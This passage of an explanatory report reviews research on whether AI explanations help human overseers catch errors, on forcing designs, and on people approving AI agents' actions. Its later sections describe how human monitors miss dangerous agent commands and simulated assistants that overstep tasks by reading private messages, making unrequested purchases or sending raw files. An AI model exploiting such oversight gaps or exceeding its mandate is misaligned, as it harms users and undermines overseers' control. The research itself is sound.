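| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself contained mistakes. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant, and it was significantly larger than the gain from either of the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

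The last column doesn't support that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. Those given step-by-step reasoning caught far more errors than those given the ranked list, but so did the group given hardly any explanation.

Much of the gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%, so these radiologists had one more correct diagnosis to follow among their 20 cases. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. But it had no significant effect when they used only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. This second check is more direct, but it leaves out cases where the format might have mattered most.

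There were few errors to catch. GPT-4 was wrong about four of the 20 patients when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave a list of alternatives. These were not all the same patients, so the list's errors may simply have been more believable. Even so, it is worrying that when the list's first choice was wrong, experienced radiologists followed it well over half the time. The list apparently discouraged doubt, even though alternatives seem like they should encourage it.

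The study is therefore reasonable evidence that step-by-step reasoning can help professionals use good advice without making them more likely to follow bad advice. That would be a better result than the one for lay people judging moles. The study gives no evidence that the reasoning helped professionals catch more errors than a plain diagnosis would have.

Other professionals have responded even less to explanations. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants reviewed an AI's advice on a shift plan. Explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted or how confident they felt, although several said explanations made them more willing to act on it. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan they were supposed to check.

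### When the explanation reveals a bad reason

So far, this section has used "mistake" to mean a wrong answer. An overseer may also need to stop a system from basing decisions on something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's sex, and an explanation could be the only way to detect this.

Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues at the University of Texas tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes by an AI that predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted job-related words, and others saw explanations that highlighted gender-related words. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanations highlighted gender-related words. These overrides were no more accurate than those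 of people who saw job-related words highlighted, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than having none.

People had noticed a suspicious reason, but they couldn't tell from it which predictions were wrong. An AI might give too much weight to the word "she" and still be right that the woman is a teacher. People who saw only job-related words often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias, and were less likely to override it even where bias might have been present. A reviewer might feel reassured in the same way if a bank's explanations list only income and debts, even though other entries in the file can stand in for sex or ethnicity.

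In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found a similar response in lending. Participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down women or applicants who weren't white, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit. The explanations worked as their supporters hope, letting participants act on an objection they couldn't have formed from the default predictions alone.

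But participants whose bonuses depended on loan repayment asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because participants avoided explanations less when these were presented as purely financial or when the applicants' demographic details were hidden. Bank reviewers who are paid according to how their loans perform may also prefer not to know why the AI refused someone. In a second experiment, participants also undervalued explanations that would have made their own decisions more accurate, so people don't always avoid explanations out of guilt.

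### What the evidence adds up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known attempt to pool such research, combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. This comparison doesn't show whether explanations help, and the AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the newer studies show the same pattern. Lay people judging moles with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone, and GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

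The more recent review by Raees and Papangelis adds little evidence about professional overseers, since nearly all of the experiments it covers used lay people.

We can compare the two experiments with the clearest figures by subtracting, in each, the effect of advice alone from the effect of advice with a written explanation.

| | Added by the explanation, AI right | Added by the explanation, AI wrong | AI accuracy above which explanations raise the average |
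|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people judging moles | +4.8 points | −6.5 points | 58% |
| Medical students choosing medicines | +6.3 points | −4.9 points | 44% |

The last column shows the AI accuracy at which the gains and losses cancel out. For the lay people, this is 58%, because 58% × 4.8 is about the same as 42% × 6.5. Few institutions would buy an AI that was right less often than that. If these effects are typical, explanations will nearly always seem to help in a test that measures only average accuracy, even when they make people worse at catching errors.

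A more accurate AI would make the problem harder to see in average accuracy. If the AI in the mole experiment had been right 95% of the time and people had responded to it in the same way, written rationales would have raised average accuracy by 11.7 points and predictions alone by 7.4. The rationales' lead would have grown from about three points to more than four, but people would still have lost 21.1 points on the cases where the AI was wrong.

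The language models in the main experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4V and GPT-4o) are also much less capable than those overseers use at the end of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may write more convincing defences of the mistakes they do make. We can't tell from these experiments which change matters more to an overseer.

These studies also cover a narrow range of explanations and conditions. Most tested written rationales, and only the dermatology study tested similar cases and heat maps. None of the medical or screening experiments tested counterfactual explanations. Participants looked at 10 to 30 cases, usually in one session, and their decisions didn't affect real patients or applicants. A loan officer who reviews the same system's decisions for a year would have more chance to learn where it goes wrong, but also more time to get used to agreeing with it.

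The safest assumption for a bank is that a written rationale will probably make its reviewers follow the AI more and can't be relied on to expose errors. The bank can test this by mixing old applications with known outcomes, including some the AI got wrong, into its reviewers' work and showing the rationale for only half of the old applications. With about 200 AI errors in each half, the test could detect a fall from 40% to 27% in the share of errors that reviewers catch, but not a much smaller fall.

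## Why do explanations persuade people when the AI is wrong?

Explanations often make an AI's wrong answers more persuasive, even though they should give a careful reader some sign of the mistake. Written rationales led lay people to accept more of an AI's mistakes about moles, and led screeners at MIT Solve to agree more with rejections that rested on judgement. One theory is that most explanations contain nothing a reader could use to check the answer. Another is that people could check but don't find it worth the effort.

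### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the reader check whether the AI's answer is correct.

In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can believe the AI, ignore it or solve the maze alone. Always believing it makes the person as accurate as the AI, and ignoring it leaves their accuracy unchanged. But if the AI marks its route, the person can trace it. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI is right, and if it crosses a wall, the person can discard it and solve the maze themselves. They have to solve the maze only when the AI's route fails, so the two together can be more accurate than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

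Many problems in computer science are similarly slow to solve and quick to check. For example, it can take an enormous search to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

A marked route through a maze can show a reader that an exit is reachable, but if the route crosses a wall, the exit may still be reachable another way. The explanation also has to fit the question. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a valid route to one of them helps little, and Fok and Weld expect that a reader would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

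A list of feature weights doesn't let a reviewer check whether a loan prediction is correct. Suppose a bank's system predicts that an applicant won't repay, and lists her missing credit history and the size of the loan as the main reasons. The reviewer can confirm both facts in the file, but they would be true whether or not she repays. The weights describe how the system reached its answer, and whether that answer was right won't be known for several years.

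Such explanations can sometimes reveal a serious flaw, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark on the scan that lies outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this rarely helps, because an AI often makes a bad decision for a believable reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a reader who rejects its answer because of the explanation may reject a correct one. Whether or not the AI is right, a doctor who distrusts the explanation still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

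Reviewers can't catch some errors, whatever explanation they get. If two applicants have identical files and one repays while the other defaults, no reviewer could have told them apart. Reviewers can't check a bank's forecast when the decision is made, but they can check the entries in its explanation, for example by comparing an income figure with a payslip.

To support their theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did in five tasks, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true when people saw just a recommendation and a confidence score, without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were known. The five tasks with checkable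 explanations were mazes, trivia and reading questions, which have definite answers, so the type of question may matter as much as the explanation. Fok and Weld add that, for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful.

### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat following the AI as a choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of engaging with the case against what they stand to gain. Vasconcelos and colleagues put this in words, but a simple version fits in one line. Checking is worthwhile when

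p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the share of its errors that checking would reveal, L is the decision-maker's loss from a wrong decision, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. Checking also has to be more worthwhile than working out the case alone.

In this invented example, a bank's AI is wrong in 15 of 100 cases, and each wrong decision leaves the reviewer with 40 minutes of later work, such as answering complaints.

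| What the reviewer does | Minutes spent per case | AI errors caught | Minutes saved later, per case | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Checks a reason with the relevant document attached | 2 | 60% | 3.6 | +1.6 |
| Checks the same reason by searching the file | 10 | 60% | 3.6 | −6.4 |
| Decides the case alone | 15 | 80% | 4.8 | −10.2 |

Checking saves an average of 0.15 × 0.6 × 40 = 3.6 minutes per case. That justifies a two-minute check but not a ten-minute one, so the reviewer does best to accept everything if the bank doesn't attach the document. Reviewers have less reason to look for errors as the AI improves. If it were wrong in only 5 cases out of 100, the saving would fall to 1.2 minutes, and even the two-minute check would take longer than it saves.

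L includes only the reviewer's own loss. A wrong refusal could mean that the applicant loses a home while the reviewer loses only 40 minutes. The inequality is also consistent with Fok and Weld's theory. If an explanation can't reveal errors, d is close to zero, and higher stakes will not make the explanation worth reading.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online workers in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right about as often (83.5%). The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, and others also saw its route marked on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

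On easy and medium mazes, marking the route made no clear difference to overreliance. On hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. This fits the idea that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answer easier to check, since a marked route saves little work in a maze someone can solve at a glance.

In the second study, the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to follow step by step. Overreliance was higher than with the marked route and no different than with no explanation. In the fourth study, people followed the AI's errors less often when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

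The fifth study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's chosen exit, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The offer changed with each choice until the researchers could estimate the amount. People gave up about 19 more credits for a marked route than for written directions, and about 17 more for a marked route in a medium maze than in an easy one. So they were willing to give up more pay for explanations that saved them more work.

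In an exploratory third study, the marked route turned blue wherever it continued past a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. This is the most dramatic result, but it deserves the least weight because only 15 people saw this version, and a program that can colour the illegal part of a route could also reject the route. Real explanations rarely help this much. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques whose explanations are much easier to check than the task is to do, and suggests that "maybe we need to build some".

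### Two kinds of difficulty

Explanations that help with hard mazes may not help with hard loan cases. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the reverse of the maze result in a different task. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI gave its prediction, and about half the participants also saw the words that counted most for and against it.

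The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if answers were spread evenly over all five. A biography on which 84% agreed scored 0.2, and one on which 52% agreed scored 0.6. The 14 biographies with wrong predictions scored from 0.1 to 0.66.

On easy cases, people with explanations agreed with the AI's errors less often than people without them. This advantage shrank as cases got harder, and on the hardest ones people with explanations agreed with the errors slightly more often. The change with difficulty was significant for agreement with wrong predictions (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). No single group of cases (easy, medium or hard) showed a significant effect after adjusting for what people had answered without AI. This is moderate evidence that explanations help on easy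 cases, with no sign that they help on hard ones.

"Hard" means different things in the two studies. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one clear answer, and tracing a marked route is quick. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but two professions fit it. If the AI predicts "surgeon" and highlights "hospital", a reader who already knows the person is a physician can see that the word is weak evidence, but a reader who can't decide between the two professions has nothing to check the highlighted word against.

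The result for easy biographies is hard to explain with a theory based only on effort, because people could have decided those cases quickly by themselves. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference in those cases. Fok and Weld's theory fits better, since people who know the answer can use it to judge the explanation.

Reviewing a loan application is more like assessing a biography than solving a maze. A bank that sends its reviewers only borderline applications is using explanations where they are least likely to help. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them for large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut content moderation cases, where a supervisor needs to spot obvious mistakes quickly.

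### Do people read explanations at all?

People can't check an explanation they haven't read. While studying trust, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many participants barely looked at the explanations. The analysis covers 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, answering once before seeing the AI's suggestion and again afterwards. One group got no explanation. The others saw which facts had counted most, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

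To catch inattentive participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. But this was the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already given the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. Across all the cases, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Skipping the explanation did no obvious harm. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those given after more than 20 seconds, probably because people answered the easy cases quickly.

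When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. This figure includes the group that saw no explanations, so it measures the influence of the AI's advice overall, not just of its explanations. People switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they were only somewhat able to tell good advice from bad.

People switched more often when shown text or bar charts than when shown no explanation. People with no experience of AI who read text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. They seem to have found the text convincing without learning from it which answers to trust. Experienced users who read text did better, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. These figures come from small subgroups in an exploratory analysis. Spillner and colleagues had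 also replaced the AI before testing text and bar charts, so some of the difference between formats may come from the new AI's suggestions.

### Does a more persuasive story persuade more people?

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any prediction. Marusich and colleagues tested whether the most forceful writing does the most damage. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil would pass a class. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, which appeared word by word so that people would read it. After each of the 20 test cases, the program showed people whether their answer was right.

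The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more when they saw explanations than when they saw predictions alone, but the increase was significant only for neutral explanations. It was smaller for the somewhat persuasive version and smallest for the extreme version, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language suspicious.

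A further, unplanned analysis suggests that following the AI more did not make people more accurate because much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. This was true even though participants learned the right answer after every case and could see how often the AI failed. A bank will not remove the problem by telling its language model to write in a neutral tone, because the neutral explanations had the clearest effect.

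### Trust and shifted responsibility

Explanations may also change how people see the AI and their own role. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that it was wrong half the time. About half the participants saw which features of the car had influenced each estimate. On average, people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once in the 12 cases, and corrected a wrong answer with its help 0.6 times.

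In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had seen explanations rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with more switches from right to wrong. In the statistical model, the paths through these two beliefs add 0.428 to the link between transparency and wrong switches. A direct effect of −0.255, perhaps from people who used the explanation to spot errors, reduces the net increase to 0.173.

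The evidence that explanations caused the wrong switches is much weaker. Explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.192 in the same model, so their effect through transparency is 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and switching wrongly was 0.105, which is too small to be significant among 200 people. Matschak and colleagues also measured trust and responsibility after the task, so people who had followed the AI all along might have called it competent and responsible to justify having done so.

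### Which cause fits the evidence?

These studies suggest four possible causes, which can operate together.

| Possible cause | What we would expect | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| A coherent story persuades | Prose sways people more than a bare prediction does, especially when they are unsure | Neutral narratives made people follow the AI more, but extra persuasion added nothing |
| The mere presence of reasons reassures | Any explanation sways people, even one they can't use | Written maze directions did not |
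| Accepting saves effort | Easier checks and higher rewards reduce overreliance | Marked routes and larger bonuses did so in hard mazes |
| Responsibility shifts to the AI | People who hold the AI responsible follow more of its errors | They did so with car prices, but reported their views only afterwards |

The idea that people accept the AI's answer to save effort has the best support, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort and rewards directly and people responded as expected. But this idea mainly explains why an explanation fails to help. Someone who ignores a tedious explanation should accept the AI's errors as often as someone who never received one, which is what happened with the written directions. Saving effort doesn't explain why people given a rationale accept more errors than people without one, unless they read the rationale instead of looking at the case. That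 may happen, since people given explanations in the nurse-scheduling study spent less time looking at the plan they were supposed to check.

The mere presence of reasons is the least likely cause. Empty explanations can raise trust, but if any reasons were enough to change decisions, the written directions should have increased overreliance. Heat maps should also have harmed people's judgments of moles about as much as written rationales did, but they seem to have done much less harm. The hidden instruction that 87% of people missed can't show that explanations change minds without being read, because those people already agreed with the AI.

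A coherent story is therefore the most likely reason for the extra harm. This explanation fits the results for moles, for neutral narratives and for the screeners' judgement-based rejections. But prose also takes longer to read than a heat map and contains more information, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

It is plausible, but largely untested, that people accept the AI's answer because they can shift responsibility to it. The effect of larger bonuses fits this explanation as well as the explanation that people want to save effort, because a bonus gives them a personal stake in the answer. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling some participants that they will have to justify their decisions, while keeping the pay and the AI's explanations the same.

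### Do long, dull experiments create the problem?

In many experiments, people judge 20 to 50 similar cases in one sitting, with little at stake. Participants may get bored and start accepting whatever answer the AI gives. If so, the results could exaggerate how often people at work follow an AI's mistakes.

*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this objection with 47 people and 50 biographies of the same kind. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Each set of five contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance throughout.

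In the single-session groups, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first set to about 60% in the last, and people spent less and less time on each case. That supports the objection. But short sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance, and in one analysis it was higher with them. Across the short sessions, overreliance rose when people had explanations and fell slightly when they didn't. With so few participants, none of these differences between groups is reliable. People also complained about the number of sessions, so spreading out the work may have replaced one annoyance with another. Zhang and colleagues regard the question as open.

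Boredom alone can't explain why people given rationales did worse than people given only predictions, since both groups judged the same number of cases. Some of the harmful effects also appeared in short experiments, such as the one with 12 photographs of moles. The point about low stakes is stronger. If a bonus of 50 cents reduces overreliance, experiments that pay a flat fee probably overstate it.

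Mistakes matter more in real workplaces, but checking the AI often takes more effort there too. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. The long runs of similar cases in the experiments may also be more realistic than they seem, since a reviewer with forty files to finish in an afternoon faces the same thing. The Medicare figures from Texas don't show whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to overrule an AI. In the test closest to real work, at MIT Solve, written rationales swayed experts too.

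## What gets an overseer to check a case independently?

Reviewers often accept an AI's answer because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. A better-written explanation doesn't change that, so researchers have tried changing when the explanation appears and what the reviewer must do before reading it. They call features that interrupt a quick, intuitive decision "cognitive forcing functions".

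In the best-known early experiment, from 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked people to cut the carbohydrates in a meal with help from a simulated AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe its three forcing designs, which made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. When the AI was wrong, people followed it less often with these designs than with an ordinary explanation or a statement of the AI's uncertainty. When it was right, they did about as well either way. But participants found the forcing designs more demanding, and trusted and liked them less, so reviewers who could choose their own software would probably not choose these designs.

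### Judging the case first

In this design, the reviewer sees only the file, records a decision, then sees the AI's answer and may change the decision. This is meant to keep the reviewer from starting with the AI's answer. In a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

Other results are less clear. Cabitza and colleagues found in 2023 that doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first were more accurate overall but more easily misled by its errors. Some of those who answered first clung to their own diagnosis, while others later trusted the AI too much, depending on whether it had agreed with them. In the dermatology study, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy.

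People who answer a question before seeing an AI's suggestion can still give up a correct answer when the AI is wrong. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then after seeing the AI's suggestion. In 203 cases, the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and in 94 of these (46%) the person gave up the right answer.

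This is also the slowest design, because the reviewer has to work out every case unaided. If that takes 15 minutes a file, forty files take ten hours. A bank could instead hide the AI's answer on four randomly chosen files in every forty. Reviewing those four unaided would take an hour and would show the bank how often its reviewers disagree with the AI when they haven't seen its answer.

### Arguments on both sides

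The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a larger change, in which the system would lay out the evidence for and against several hypotheses and leave the choice to the person, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. For the loan applicant, the system might list her steady work as evidence that she will repay and her missing credit history as evidence that she won't. A reviewer who knows that she spent ten years abroad could discount the missing history and weigh the remaining evidence.

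If a system lists hypotheses and evidence without recommending a decision, reviewers have no recommendation to rubber-stamp. However, they have more to read, and they lose the benefit of the AI's judgement in cases where it is better than theirs. The system also still selects which hypotheses and evidence to list.

Listing several options is not enough to get an overseer to check a case independently. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list mostly followed its first choice, even when it was wrong. But a ranked list is still a recommendation, and this one came with no reasons against its first choice.

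*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026; preprint 2025) is a closer test of two-sided argument. Its simulated AI still made a recommendation, but sometimes added reasons that the recommendation might be wrong. For example, it might suggest bronchitis and then mention a symptom that pointed to a different diagnosis.

In one task, graduates answered school science questions with two options each. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Each person worked through 30 problems, first answering alone, then seeing the AI's answer and confidence, and then giving a final answer. The program then showed them the right answer and asked them to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each version of the science task had 30 people, and each version of the medical task had 20.

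Trust strongly predicted whether people accepted the AI's advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI add a supporting explanation when trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation when it was above 8.

Across several comparisons, inappropriate reliance (the overreliance rate plus the underreliance rate) fell by 9% to 38%, and accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. The headline figures of 38% and 20% are the best results, and they cover only moments when trust was very low or very high and the person had first disagreed with the AI.

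The team repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and two groups of 30 people:

| | No adaptation | Explanation adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right final decisions, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Rejected right advice, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

People made fewer mistakes of both kinds, which is better than just becoming more or less willing to agree. Showing explanations every time did not work as well. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust who always saw counter-explanations did worse than people who saw none, perhaps because they stopped reading them closely.

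The comparison is not purely random, because an explanation can change someone's trust and therefore which of their later cases count as low-trust or high-trust. A bank would also struggle to copy the design. Its reviewers don't learn the right answer after each case, and may not learn it for years. Rating their trust after every file would be tiresome, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably detect low or high trust from behaviour alone. A bank could more easily show counter-arguments on a random share of files.

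### Ten seconds, or a click

A forced pause takes much less effort. In another of the science experiments, people with high trust saw the AI's answer and a request to consider it carefully, then had to wait ten seconds before submitting their own. They relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. People with low trust instead waited ten seconds for the AI's answer while seeing a message that it was thinking, and this did not help. During the useful pause, people could compare the question with the AI's answer.

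A ten-second pause on each of forty files adds less than seven minutes in total. That pause is long enough to reread a short science question, but not to find a payslip in a loan file. On long cases, it may only irritate the reviewer.

With explanations on request, the reviewer sees the AI's answer and can click to see its reasons. This saves reading time, but reviewers who already agree with the AI have little reason to click. Explanations on request were among the forcing designs that worked in 2021, but *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that in an earlier study, no type of explanation on request significantly reduced overreliance.

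Forcing designs might mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that such people generally did better than others in the meal experiment, but its own loan study of 288 people found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in the trait. With results this mixed, it is too early to match designs to reviewers' personalities.

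### What the wider comparisons add

Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of support, with 18 people using each: text explanations, visual explanations, the AI's confidence, a prompt for the person's own confidence, questions from the AI, and a chart of how well the person and the AI had done so far. People answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with the added support.

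The paper's abstract and its detailed results differ on which of these improved accuracy. Both list showing the AI's confidence, but the abstract adds text explanations and the chart, while the detailed results add visual explanations. Prompting people for their own confidence and asking them questions made no significant difference. The added support always came last, so some of the improvement may come from considering the case a second time. The study is modest evidence that showing the AI's confidence improves accuracy, and it doesn't clearly rank the other methods.

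Romeo and Conti review 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and wrong suggestions cut even the most experienced readers' accuracy from 82% to 46%. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that getting people to verify answers is more promising. They didn't pool the results into one estimate and excluded conference papers, which are where computer scientists publish much of their work.

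One study in the review, by Kupfer and colleagues, used a dashboard for choosing job applicants. People who checked the AI's recommendations thoroughly made better decisions. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. This is some evidence against the idea that people follow an AI mainly to shift responsibility. A warning also takes less work than redesigning the screen, though it might lose its effect once reviewers have read it many times.

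### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Its overseer usually gets a request for approval before a risky step and can open a log of everything the agent has done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. Each request interrupts that task.

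Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

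Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that automated check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Still, the commands were obviously dangerous, and the refusal rate was so low that developers could refuse several times as often and still miss most of them.

As users gain experience with an agent, they use automatic approval more but also interrupt more often. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the share is above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*. Over the same span, the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about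 9%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this to mean that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes people catch. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust.

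Many requests also give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request lacked the information they needed. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run.

### Do fewer requests get more attention?

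Asking reviewers to check fewer actions might improve safety if requests wear them out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model in which each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions past a certain point lets more bad ones through. The model assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it can't show that they do.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested the effect of fewer requests on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

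One group decided whether to approve each action. In a second group, an AI allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to people, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI filters the requests | Own rules |
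|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved, when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The AI's filter was close to an ideal risk ranking, since seven of the ten requests it selected deserved a refusal. People who saw only those ten saved time, but they did not check more closely and approved no fewer excessive actions than people who saw all 18.

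Rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. The 67% partly reflects who was still being asked, since people who objected most to an action could block it with "never". But the total blocked was still the lowest, even counting those automatic refusals. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

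A participant might also have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the study counts as excessive. Two minutes is too short for anyone to get very tired, so the experiment is weak evidence about a developer who faces hundreds of requests a day. It does show that a good filter isn't enough if people can't see or don't consider whether an action belongs to the task.

### Can a readable summary replace the log?

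Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the overseer can find the problem only by connecting this request with an earlier step.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used cases like this to compare four approval screens. They gave each screen to 20 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first screen briefly described the next action, and the second gave its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but combined the relevant steps into a statement of the result, such as "The attachment was built from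 raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting log entries.

| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Linked summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Safe requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
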